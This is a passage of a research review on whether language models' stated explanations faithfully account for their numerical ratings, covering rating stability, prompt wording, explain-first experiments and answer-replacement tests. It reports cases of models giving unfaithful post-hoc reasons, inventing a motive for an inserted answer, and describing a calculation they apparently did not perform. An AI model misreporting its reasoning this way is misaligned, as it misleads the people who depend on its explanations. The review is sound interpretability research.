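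Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, seem to have found the opposite, that models' outputs are more human-like than what underlies them. They had 211 students and several models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2, rate 240 sentences from 1 to 10 on 40 questions, such as whether the sentence was sarcastic. Overall, GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.74 under one prompt and 0.76 under another. The researchers then used the 40 ratings to calculate how far apart each pair of sentences was, for models and for people. GPT-4's distances correlated less closely with people's, at 0.63 and 0.64. The small model Llama 3.2 was an exception under the first prompt, with correlations of 0.31 for ratings and 0.49 for distances.

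The studies don't conflict, because Bollepally and colleagues derived their "representational" measure from the same ratings as their direct one, not from activations. For the direct comparison, they averaged the ratings within each category of sentence, such as idioms or slang, which can hide differences between individual sentences. For instance, a model's average rating for idioms might be close to people's even if it rates different pairs of idioms as similar. This matters because an explanation usually concerns one pair of items, and good agreement on averages is little evidence of agreement on any one pair.

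### How stable the ratings need to be

Before asking why a model rated a shark above a cow, a researcher should check that it reliably does so. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), models rated the moral value and other qualities of items from −10 to 10, ten items at a time. When the other items in the prompt changed, ratings of the same item varied with a standard deviation of about 2.4, equivalent to about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

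In the first version of the dolphin example, the case against the explanation depended on a 30-point gap between the shark and cow ratings. If each rating had a standard deviation of 12, the gap would have a standard deviation of about 17, so a single rating of each pair would be poor evidence. Averaging ten independent ratings of each pair would reduce the gap's standard deviation to about 5. Asking about each pair in a separate conversation would also remove the influence of other items in the prompt.

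The number of repeats needed depends on the model and on how the researcher uses it. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three models predicted survey answers ten times each. Consistency between runs, where 1 is perfect, was about 0.97 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) collected ratings of metaphors from GPT-4o-mini in two sessions. The correlations between sessions were 0.98 or 0.99 through the API, but ranged from 0.66 to 0.91 in the ordinary chat window.

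A model's average answer can be stable even when its individual answers vary. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) tested 50 models on personality questionnaires in which some items appeared twice. For three items with identical prompts, only 70.5 per cent of the paired answers matched exactly, with a correlation of 0.55. Each model's average over 35 other repeated items was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.92. So even when a model's average is reliable, a researcher may be reading its explanation of an unusual individual answer.

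### Changing the wording and the scale

Repeating one prompt cannot show whether the rating depends on the prompt's wording. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found that prompts with the same meaning differed substantially in how well their scores for research articles matched reference scores. Lowering the temperature makes the answers to one prompt more alike, but it doesn't make the answers to different prompts agree.

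*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how to separate these sources of variation, using simulated politeness scores for written requests. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt had a reliability of 0.91 to 0.94. But when Kishore also counted differences between prompts and models as error, the reliability of a single score was only 0.74. Five runs of the same prompt raised it to 0.78, while one run of each of four prompts raised it to 0.84.

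A study of one model's explanations doesn't need to count disagreement with other models as error. Recalculating Kishore's example for a single fixed model gives a reliability of about 0.84 for one rating, 0.89 for the average of four runs of one prompt, and 0.96 for the average of one run of each of four prompts. The exact figures don't apply to real models, but they show why a researcher who can collect four ratings of each pair may do better to reword the question than to repeat it. The rewording must not change the question's meaning. "How closely related are these animals?" is a different question from "How similar are these animals?", and class should matter more when judging relatedness.

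The rating scale also affects the scores. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity. They changed only whether the scale allowed decimals, how many points it had or whether it included negative numbers. After all scores were converted to a common scale, one such change shifted a score by about a tenth of that scale's length on average, and about 20 per cent of texts moved between low, middle and high. Detailed scoring instructions did not help. Toxicity scores were the most sensitive, perhaps because toxicity runs from none to a lot, so negative numbers make little sense for it. Similarity also runs from none to a lot, so a scale that starts at zero seems safer.

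Similarity ratings may be more stable than these results suggest. Li and colleagues compared scores on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. For sentence similarity, agreement between scales was between 0.91 and 0.97 for Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When Mistral 7B scored open-ended chatbot answers, agreement across the three scales was 0.48. But the sentence pairs come from a standard test with fairly clear answers, and agreement on pairs of occupations or moral offences might be closer to that for the chatbot answers.

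Before reading any explanation, researchers should therefore repeat each question in fresh conversations, ask it in several equivalent wordings, reverse the order of the pair, and try at least one other scale. They can then compare the variation in ratings with what the explanation asserts. The explanation "Chiefly because both are mammals" ranks one factor above others, so the ratings can test it only if the relevant gap in ratings is clearly larger than the changes that rewording produces. If the shark is sometimes rated above the cow and sometimes below it, the ratings give no stable ranking of class and habitat to compare with the explanation.

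The researcher should also keep the individual ratings after averaging them, because each explanation accompanies only one rating. An average of 80, for example, may come from ratings of 70, 80 and 90.

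## Studies that read ratings and explanations side by side

Once a model's ratings are stable enough to compare, a researcher can collect an explanation with each rating and check whether the two match. Most such studies use scores other than similarity ratings, such as essay marks or ratings of political risk, but the procedure would be much the same for similarity.

### Relating the explanations to the ratings

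The researcher codes each explanation for the factors it cites, using categories like those psychologists develop for people's answers. For pairs of animals, the codes might be class, habitat and body shape. Each code should also record whether the factor supports a higher or lower rating, because "both are mammals" and "only one is a mammal" both mention class but support opposite ratings. The researcher then compares the codes with the ratings, and a second coder checks the coding.

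It is misleading to pool all the pairs and check whether explanations that cite a shared class come with higher ratings. A model has little reason to write "both are mammals" about a dolphin and a shark, so nearly all the explanations that cite a shared class will come from pairs of mammals, which also share lungs, warm blood and much else. If any of those features raised the ratings, explanations that cite class would come with higher ratings even if class itself had no effect.

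Comparing explanations of the same pair avoids this problem. Suppose a model rates the similarity of a dolphin and a sea lion 100 times. In 80 runs the explanation cites their shared class, and those ratings average 81. The other 20 average 76. The animals are the same in every run, so their properties can't account for the five-point difference. It comes from something that varied between runs and was associated with mentioning class.

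Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared ratings with explanations on a large scale in *Nine Raters, One Index*, which has since been updated with models from 2026. Nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.2, judged how far generative AI could speed up 44 work tasks in each of 25 occupational groups, a total of 1,100 combinations. For each combination, each model gave a one-sentence explanation and probabilities for several levels of usefulness. The researchers combined the probabilities into a score from 0 to 1. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then coded 18,583 explanations with 14 tags. Some tags marked things AI could do for the task, and others marked a need for human involvement or an explicit limitation of AI.

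Across all the combinations, each additional mention of something AI could do went with a score 0.084 higher on average, and each stated limitation with a score 0.106 lower. Comparing only explanations of the same task in the same occupation reduced these differences to 0.040 and 0.056. About half of the overall association therefore came from differences between tasks. The other half remained when the task was the same, so the explanations carried information about the particular score they accompanied as well as about the task.

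The content of GPT-4o's explanations gave a reader much less information about its scores than the content of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did. Within the same combination, the association between mentions of usefulness and scores was 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.089 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

To check the coding, Henseke and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash code 10,989 of the explanations again. The two coders agreed 87.4 per cent of the time on average across the 14 tags, and their counts of the three main kinds of tag correlated at 0.75 to 0.87. This agreement is reassuring but not conclusive. Two coders can agree often on a rare tag because both usually leave it out, and two language models may misread a sentence in the same way. Dewitt and colleagues' guide to coding people's explanations rules out a language model as second coder, so they would presumably want two people to check a sample.

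Explanations of similarity may be harder to code. *A Nurse is Blue and Elephant is Rugby* (Yehudai, Karidi and colleagues, 2024) used questions such as "If a doctor were a color, what color would it be?" People answered 75 such questions and explained their answers, and two raters sorted the explanations into seven categories, including perceptual similarity and word association. The raters agreed on only 61.5 per cent of the explanations. The researchers trained a classifier that matched the human codes 60.1 per cent of the time, and applied it to explanations from Mistral 7B and several Llama models. The models' explanations fell into the categories in roughly the same proportions as people's.

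Yehudai and colleagues took this as a sign that models and people rely on similar kinds of similarity, but said the idea needed more testing. The evidence is weak because the models were explaining people's answers, not their own. Mistral 7B still gave an explanation that one of the researchers considered sensible for 87 per cent of the questions. A model can evidently give a good reason for a choice it did not make, as Johansson's participants did with the swapped photographs.

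### Estimating scores from the stated reasons

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) goes further and calculates scores from the explanations. A language model compares two items at a time, lists the features on which they differ and identifies the stronger item on each. Another request to a language model groups different wordings of the same feature. A statistical model then combines thousands of these judgements to estimate each item's score on each feature.

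The researchers tested the method on 200 artificial cover letters in which they had planted 16 relevant features, such as years of experience and education level. The method recovered all 16, while GPT-5.4 found 13 when it read the whole collection at once. The stated differences therefore described the letters accurately. But the researchers did not ask the judging model whom to hire, so the test did not measure whether such statements faithfully explain a decision.

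Another version of the method does include a decision. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash) chose the better of two student essays, then listed the qualities that the winner had more of. They did this for 2,000 pairs from each of two collections of 100 essays. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning modes and required the choice first, so these were post-hoc explanations. Two formulas connect the choices with the reasons:

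probability of choosing the first essay = σ(sum of its leads on all features + *β*)

probability of citing a feature = σ(the winner's lead on that feature + *γ*)

A "lead" is the difference between the two essays' scores on a feature, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.73 and −1 becomes 0.27. *β* allows for a preference for whichever essay comes first. Each feature has its own *γ*, which allows for a judge's habit of mentioning that feature. If *γ* is −1 for vocabulary, for example, the judge cites vocabulary 27 per cent of the time when the essays are equal on it and 73 per cent of the time when the winner leads by 2. The software searches for the feature scores that make the observed choices and citations most likely.

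These formulas also treat the omission of a feature as evidence that the winner had little or no lead on it. Dewitt and colleagues give omissions little weight in people's explanations, but using them is more reasonable here because each essay appears in 40 comparisons and no single omission counts for much.

A judge might cite vocabulary out of habit, whatever the essays are like. Arnaudo and colleagues tested this by predicting citations in comparisons they had not used to estimate the scores. They compared the full method with a version that gives each feature a fixed chance of being cited. The full method's squared error was 3 to 23 per cent lower, depending on the judge and the collection. So the citations did follow differences between the essays, but knowing those differences improved the predictions only modestly.

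The researchers treat the spread of a judge's scores on a feature as a measure of its importance to that judge. On one collection, all four judges gave about the same importance to control of the thesis (0.94 to 1.01), but the importance of sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The judges' overall essay scores correlated well with human marks (0.77 to 0.92).

These results don't establish what the judges rewarded, because the formula for the choice assumes that the cited features produced it. Suppose that a judge favoured longer essays, although the researchers had told it to ignore length, and that longer essays tended to have richer vocabulary. The judge would choose the longer essay and cite its vocabulary. The formulas have no term for length, so the method would attribute the whole effect to vocabulary, and the scores could still agree well with human marks.

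### Agreement in scores and agreement in reasons

Two models that give the same score may have different reasons for it. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, compared the scores and explanations of seven inexpensive models available in November 2025, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The models read the question-and-answer part of 1,946 earnings calls between large American companies and analysts, scored each call on thirteen measures, such as sentiment and political risk, and briefly justified the scores.

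The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged only 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.76 for how much a company's culture favoured innovation, and 0.32 for integrity. Newer and more powerful models disagreed less, but still substantially. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the reliable scores. When both models in a pair reported high confidence, the correlation was slightly lower, at 0.48.

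Boustanifar and Mansouri compared the explanations by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the cosine similarity between lists. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. For sentiment, the average similarity was only 0.69, even though the scores agreed closely. The researchers conclude that agreement in scores can hide differences in what the models emphasise.

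This may well be true, but 0.69 and 0.85 are not comparable. The correlation measures whether two models put the calls in a similar order, while the cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are. Average cosine similarity ranged from 0.41 to 0.73 across the measures, so the explanations for sentiment were among the more similar ones. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two explanations from the same model when it scores the same call twice. If that were also about 0.7, there would be no sign that the models had different reasons.

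On a call in November 2024, managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs might affect the company. OpenAI's model scored the call 0.75 for political risk and quoted the remarks about tariffs. Alibaba's Qwen model scored it 0.00, though its explanation also mentioned the tariff discussion. The other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. OpenAI's model and Qwen had apparently picked out the same passage but differed on whether tariffs are a political risk. Similarly, two models could both cite the shared class of a dolphin and a sea lion, but one could rate the pair at 80 and the other at 50 because class counts for more in the first.

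Qwen's explanation is also misleading, which nobody could tell by reading it alone. It reads as a judgement about Best Buy, but Qwen would probably have given almost any company a zero. Both Qwen and Anthropic's model gave a political risk of exactly 0.00 to more than 99 per cent of the calls.

### Why similar wording is weak evidence of similar reasons

Explanations of the same item tend to mention the same things, even when they give different reasons. "Tariffs pose a serious political risk" and "tariffs pose no serious political risk" contradict each other but share five of their seven distinct words, so their word overlap is 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. "Both are mammals" and "they belong to the same class" give much the same reason but share no words, so their overlap is 0. In the study of earnings calls, average overlaps were between 0.15 and 0.31. Cosine similarity handles synonyms better, but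 it is also affected by topic, length and style.

In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters*, Hua, Jiao and Song (2025) had seven older models score 30 emails by students of Chinese from 0 to 6, and compared the models' explanations with those of an experienced rater. They found no tendency for a model's explanation to be closer to the rater's when the two had given the same score. We would expect such a tendency if similar wording were a good sign of similar reasons.

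| Model | Similarity when the scores matched | Similarity when they differed by one point |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

With only 30 emails, the small increases may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that explanations were more alike when the scores matched. The model and the rater may really have had similar reasons when their scores differed by a point, since two people can notice the same errors and penalise them differently. We can't tell from the similarity of the wording whether they did.

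*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used a measure that accounts for how similar explanations are in general. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to score the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents, from −5 to +5, and of 15 hypothetical reforms, from 1 to 5. The configurations were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two settings. Each score came with a comment of at most 100 characters.

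Vasilyev took one model's comments on an item and ranked another model's comments on all the items by how similar they were. If the two models write similar things about each item, the second model's comments on the same item should rank first. The average score between different models, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.80 to 0.84 for the presidential actions, depending on the similarity measure. A random order would score about 0.025. Two runs of the same model averaged 0.92 to 0.95 over the actions and reforms.

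This design is better than a bare average because it shows how much more similar comments on the same item are than comments on different items. But as Vasilyev points out, part of the success comes from topic words that every model uses for a given item. A comment on a law about health insurance will probably mention insurance, whatever the model's reason for its score. The result shows that the comments are about the right items, but not that the models had the same reasons for their scores.

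Vasilyev also had the models state whether each reform's effect on lives, income or institutions had determined its score, which made their reasons easy to compare. Only 51 of the 4,500 answers departed from the usual choice for that reform. Yet the scores that two configurations gave the same reform on the same day differed by 0.41 to 0.86 points on average, depending on which two were compared. So the models could agree almost perfectly on the main reason and still give different scores. But with just three options, many of the answers would have been obvious from the type of reform, and a model could have chosen the right one without using it to set the score.

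### When the score is a similarity rating

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, asked models to rate how similar another model was to themselves. The five models were Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Each answered 150 questions from each of four tests, which covered personality, moral choices, puzzles about rational decisions and expert knowledge. A judging model then read another model's answers, reasoning or both, and rated the similarity as a percentage, but the judge did not see its own answers. The researchers also calculated similarity directly, usually as the share of questions on which two models gave the same answer.

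Nearly all of the scores, both the models' ratings and the researchers' measurements, were between 62 and 99 per cent. The exception was the measured agreement on questions of expert knowledge, which was much lower. The models still rated one another as very similar on those questions, even though they often gave different answers.

The two kinds of score also varied for different reasons. Measured agreement depended mostly on the test, while the models' ratings depended much more on which model was judging than on the test or the model being judged. This makes it harder to treat a rating as a fact about the pair.

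A judge could reasonably think that two models reason alike even if they reach different answers to hard problems, so a rating of 80 need not mean that the models would give the same answer to 80 per cent of the questions. High ratings on the expert questions are therefore not necessarily mistakes. But that possibility doesn't explain why the ratings depended so heavily on the judge.

When the judges saw only the other model's answers, without its written reasoning, their ratings fell for every model, and fell sharply on the personality test. When they saw only the reasoning, the results were much the same as when they saw both. Perhaps models explain themselves in similar ways, so that another model's reasoning looks familiar even when its decisions don't. A judge that can't see its own answers has to guess how it would have responded, and a familiar style may influence that guess.

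In a later part of the study, the ratings affected the models' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. When the players saw their measured agreement on the expert questions, they defected nearly every time, and the mean payoff was 1.02. The mean payoff was 1.62 when they instead saw the ratings that models had given after reading both answers and reasoning.

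Kundu and colleagues studied the ratings and their effects on cooperation, not whether the judges could explain their ratings. A researcher studying the explanations would need to record whether the judge wrote them before or after its rating. If a judge compares the two models in writing before it gives a number, that comparison is not a post-hoc explanation, and its agreement with the number is unsurprising.

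In an older study, *Entity Matching using Large Language Models* (2023), Peeters, Steiner and Bizer asked for numbers in the explanation instead of the judgement. They asked GPT-4 for a yes-or-no judgement on whether two descriptions, such as listings from two online shops, referred to the same thing. They then asked it to list the attributes it had compared, with a similarity value for each and an importance between −1 (strongly against a match) and 1 (strongly for one). This format is more rigid than ordinary sentences, but researchers don't have to code the explanations.

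For two listings of the same video recorder, GPT-4 answered "Yes" and gave the model name a similarity of 0.85 and an importance of 0.40, and the brand 0.90 and 0.30. Over all the datasets, its similarity values correlated at 0.73 to 0.85 with two standard measures of text similarity. Peeters and colleagues took this as a sign that the values were meaningful. The values evidently described the listings reasonably well, but GPT-4 produced them after its answer and could have described the listings equally well if it had decided on some other basis.

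### From an association to a cause

A correlation between the reasons and the scores does not show that the reasons produced the scores. In the invented example with 100 runs, ratings were five points higher when the explanation cited a shared class. Class may have had more influence in those runs. But if the explanations were post-hoc, the model could have sampled a slightly higher number by chance and then written about the most impressive similarity to match it. The same doubt applies to the work tasks, where the output format put the probabilities before the explanation.

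A third factor may also affect both ratings and explanations. On five days in September 2026, Vasilyev found that Claude Opus 5 judged the presidential actions more neutrally than usual. At the highest setting, 14.3 per cent of its scores were zero, compared with 2.5 per cent on the other days before a newer version came out. The share of comments with words like "uncertain" or "contested" rose from 6.2 to 12.5 per cent. The most likely cause is an unannounced change in the service, which could have made the scores milder and the comments more doubtful without either affecting the other. Because the actions were the same every day, the association between scores and comments held within items and would otherwise seem to support the explanations.

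A model's explanation can be unreliable even when the model writes it before making a judgement. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, had models list their observations about a text and then judge whether a person or an AI had written it. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text was older than language models because it contained an early date. On texts that an AI had written from a person's ideas, Claude correctly attributed the writing to an AI 80.3 per cent of the time overall, but only 35.4 per cent when it made this argument.

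Changing every year to 2026 barely altered Opus 5.5's verdicts, although reading its explanations beside them would strongly suggest that the dates mattered. The texts in which it mentioned a date may have looked human for other reasons, and the date may have been easy to cite in support. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also mentioned dates, and the same change altered 30 of 190 of its verdicts about whose ideas a text contained. Two models can therefore give the same reason when it matters to the verdict of only one of them.

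An association between ratings and explanations is still useful, since a researcher could learn little from reasons that were the same whether the rating was 20 or 80. Reading the two together can also reveal explanations that don't fit their numbers. In the study of earnings calls, the models had to count the specific details in a text, such as names and dates, and divide by the total number of words. According to the explanation from DeepSeek's model, it estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. For ordinary English, this should give a slight overestimate, but the model's totals were about a tenth of the true number. Either its character count was far too low or it didn't do the calculation described.

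Coded explanations also show which factors a model tends to mention for a given kind of item. When Arnaudo's four judges compared essays by learners of English, the qualities most of them cited concerned vocabulary, mechanics and organisation. For persuasive essays, they mainly cited the thesis and the development of the argument. A researcher who had planned to test only the effect of spelling would learn of other factors to test.

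Researchers can also draw more specific hypotheses from the explanations. GPT-4 gave the brand an average importance of 0.78 when it decided that two shop listings matched, but −0.04 when it decided they did not. It gave the product's model name a large weight in both cases, 0.63 and −0.77. GPT-4 may have treated a shared brand as necessary for a match but far from sufficient, which would be sensible because a shop sells many products of the same brand. Or it may only have described its decisions as a sensible shopper would. To find out, a researcher would have to change the brand in one listing, leave everything else the same and ask again.

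## Experiments on whether and when the explanation is requested

A researcher can also keep the items the same and vary only the request for an explanation. The researcher asks for only a numerical rating in one version, a rating and then an explanation in a second, and an explanation and then a rating in a third. If the ratings differ between versions, the request has affected the judgement, and an explanation collected with one version may not account for the ratings from another.

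### What each version can reveal and distort

Asking for the number alone reveals nothing about the model's reasons, but it produces the rating that the researcher usually wants to explain. It also provides a baseline for the other two versions.

When the model gives the number first, the explanation is post-hoc and may reflect the computation behind the number or just make the number seem reasonable. The explanation can't change the number, but requesting it in the same prompt can, because the model processes the whole prompt before it produces anything. A researcher can avoid this by asking for the number alone and requesting the explanation in a second message.

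When the explanation comes first, the reasons can contribute to the number, but they may also change it from what the model would have given without explaining. Suppose a model rates the similarity of a dolphin and a sea lion at 70 when asked for a number alone, but at 85 after writing a paragraph about mammals. "Chiefly because both are mammals" may be a faithful explanation of the 85, but it doesn't explain the 70.

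### Opinions on affordable housing

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) compared all three versions. Three fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025 answered survey questions as American residents with a given political party and housing situation. They judged, on four-point scales, how far they would support an affordable-housing development two miles or an eighth of a mile from home, and how they would vote on it. In each version, each model gave four answers to each of 90 matched prompts, for a total of 360.

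The table compares the answers with those the same model gave when asked for a choice alone.

| Model | Answers that differed, choice first | Answers that differed, explanation first | Average change in support, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% | −0.16 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% | −0.01 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% | −0.36 |

When the explanation came first, between a fifth and more than a third of the answers differed. Qwen and Gemma became less supportive of the development. Phi-4's average hardly moved because 15.3 per cent of its answers became less supportive and 14.4 per cent became more so. Comparing only the averages would have hidden these changes.

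Some of these differences would have appeared even if the prompt had stayed the same, because the models sampled every answer afresh. The choice-first column gives a rough idea of how many, since an explanation written after a choice can't have affected that choice. On this basis, writing the explanation first accounts for nearly all of Gemma's changes but perhaps only nine percentage points of Phi-4's.

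The stated reasons changed too. Explanations written before the judgement mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. Qwen's earlier explanations also mentioned affordability less often and neighbourhoods more often, while Phi-4's mentioned uncertainty much more often. Readers would therefore get a different idea of which factors mattered in a model's judgements depending on which set of explanations they read.

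Gemma had the smallest increase in mentions of distance and the largest fall in support, while Phi-4 had the largest increase in mentions and almost no average change in support. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give little sign that writing about distance made the models more worried about a nearby development, or that the new reasons account for the new answers.

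### Choices between gambles

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) varied the kind of explanation requested. The researchers had 20 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose between pairs of gambles, such as an 80 per cent chance of gaining 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. The prompt asked for the choice only, the choice plus one brief sentence of explanation, or the choice plus a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered 324 questions ten times. The researchers compared each model's choices with those of an ideal agent that always takes the option with the higher average payoff, which in this example is the 80 per cent chance of 5,000 (0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000).

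Asking for one sentence brought most of the conversational models closer to the ideal agent, and asking for mathematics often moved them part of the way back. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further from the ideal, however. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller models trained for mathematical reasoning barely changed, presumably because they work through the problem without being asked. They also had less room to improve. Across all conditions, the leading reasoning models' choices correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 to 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the leading conversational models.

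It seems odd that, for a problem about averages, a mathematical explanation helps less than a single sentence. Ge and colleagues suggest that asking models without mathematical training for such an explanation may produce more words but no better reasoning.

The order of the choice and the explanation may also have mattered, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate its effect. Their instructions mention the choice before the explanation but don't forbid a model to explain first. If the models did put the choice first, the request alone must have changed it, which would mean that asking for a post-hoc explanation in the same prompt can change the judgement being explained.

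### Whether explaining first makes judgements more consistent

A change in the judgement may be an improvement. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models choose the better of two answers to a question. Each of the 650 questions had six answers, and the models compared every pair in both orders. A consistent judge prefers the same answer whichever comes first. The models explained before giving a verdict in the main experiment, published in December 2025, and gave only the verdict in a follow-up.

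When the answers came from six models of very different ability, removing the explanation made ten of the 13 judges less consistent. The share of pairs on which Llama 3.1 8B was inconsistent rose from 22.1 to 36.4 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 7.2 to 8.2 per cent. When all six answers came from one model, which made them harder to tell apart, removing the explanation made seven judges less consistent and six more consistent. Qwen3 30B's inconsistency rose from 41.3 to 64.9 per cent, but DeepSeek-V3's fell from 46.7 to 34.9 per cent.

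Three judges did better on the easy pairs without explicit reasoning, so Feng and colleagues go too far in calling it "a necessary sanity check for clear-cut comparisons". The results also don't fit well with their suggestion that, on hard pairs, mainly the weaker models need to explain. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 4B became more consistent without explanations, while the much stronger GPT-5-Chat became slightly less consistent.

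Another experiment by Feng and colleagues may be more useful for similarity ratings. They had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1 per cent. They infer that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair, much as people rating similarity compare different pairs in different respects. A model rating animals could state at the start that class, habitat and body shape matter, then rate every pair on those criteria. Its ratings would probably be more consistent and easier to explain. But the researcher would be studying how the model applies criteria it has just written, and would learn little about which criteria it uses when nobody asks it to state them.

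### Better judgements or the original ones

Text that comes before a numerical rating can change the rating substantially. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had 17 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several versions of Llama 3, rate the plausibility of answers to everyday questions from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some prompts included a short argument, written by GPT-4o, for or against the answer. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that bedrooms are private, and the argument against was that people often share them.

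These arguments added no evidence about the situation, but they changed the ratings. Depending on the questions and the group of models, an argument in favour raised the average rating by 0.57 to 0.64 points, and an argument against lowered it by 0.77 to 1.25. When the models saw both arguments, their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, falling by 0.32 to 0.60 points for correct answers and rising by 0.16 to 0.30 for incorrect ones.

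A model's own explanation may be less one-sided than arguments written to persuade. But similarity is easy to argue either way, so a model rating how similar a sea lion is to a dolphin might give a higher number if it happens to begin with "both are mammals" than if it begins with the sea lion's fur. Asking for likenesses and differences before every rating might not solve the problem, because it could pull all the ratings towards the middle and narrow the gap between a sea lion's rating and a sparrow's.

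Asking the model to explain before it gives a rating may improve its judgement, which is useful when the aim is to get good ratings. But a researcher who wants to know why the model gives a certain rating when asked for a number alone may end up studying a different judgement. Requesting the explanation in a later message does not affect the number, but the model can then give reasons that played no part in producing it.

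Researchers can also collect number-only ratings and compare the two sets pair by pair, but this is of limited help. If the ratings differ, the explanation probably contributed to a judgement that the researcher didn't set out to study. If they match, the original judgement seems unchanged, but the model evidently didn't need the explanation to reach it, so there is less reason to think the explanation produced the number.

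### Replacing the model's answer

Researchers can test how readily models rationalise by replacing a model's answer and asking it to give reasons for the replacement, as psychologists did with people and photographs of faces. In Wu's version, which used choices between chatbot responses, most models usually caught the swap. However, each model's original answer was still in the conversation, so the model could catch the swap by comparing the replacement with the earlier text, whereas people in the photograph experiment had no record of their choices.

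In a harder test, researchers write an answer into the model's own turn, as if the model had produced it, and let the model continue. The model then has no original judgement behind that answer to consult. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with questions about preferences and classifies the continuations. Some switch without comment to the answer the model would normally give. Others break off with words such as "hold on", or openly correct the earlier answer. One continuation reads, "My first answer leaned toward what sounds good socially." If that first answer was the inserted one, the model rejected it but still made up a motive for giving it.

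The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaces a word throughout a model's reply with an unrelated one before the model continues. Other models then judge whether the model remarks on the odd word and, separately, whether it says that someone substituted the word. A similar test could change a model's rating of 80 for a dolphin and a sea lion to 5. A model that objected might only have recognised that 5 is a strange rating for these animals, as any reader would. This would not show that it had privileged access to how it had reached 80.

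Models may be especially likely to defend an answer they take to be their own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model was more likely to keep its earlier answer when it could see that answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model: the model switched answers 33.2 per cent of the time with the earlier answer visible and 31.3 per cent with it hidden.

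But models don't always make up reasons. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* found that explanations followed whichever of ten options had come out, but it also ran a control experiment that established a secret choice and supplied a reason for it beforehand. The models gave that reason when asked later. A request for reasons can therefore produce an accurate report when the text already contains a reason, which it doesn't when a model gives a bare number and explains it afterwards.

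All of these experiments replaced choices, preferences or words. Tests that replace a numerical rating seem to be rare, although they would be simple to run. A researcher could write 75 into the model's turn in some conversations and 85 in others, and ask for an explanation each time. This is hardly a trick if the model would sometimes give each number anyway. A 75 typed by the researcher has the same effect on the explanation as a 75 sampled by the model, provided that the model would not have written a chain of thought first.

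This would help with the invented example in which ratings were five points higher when the explanation cited a shared class. If the researcher picks the ratings and the explanations still cite a shared class more often with 85 than with 75, the rating must be influencing the explanation.

### Checking whether an explanation supports its own score

A simpler check is to have another model judge whether each explanation fits its verdict. Zhang, Li and colleagues did this in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (September 2026) with two judges, Qwen 2.5 3B and GPT-OSS-20B. The judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, usually with a verdict of true or false. They explained before the verdict, after it or not at all. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether each explanation supported its verdict.

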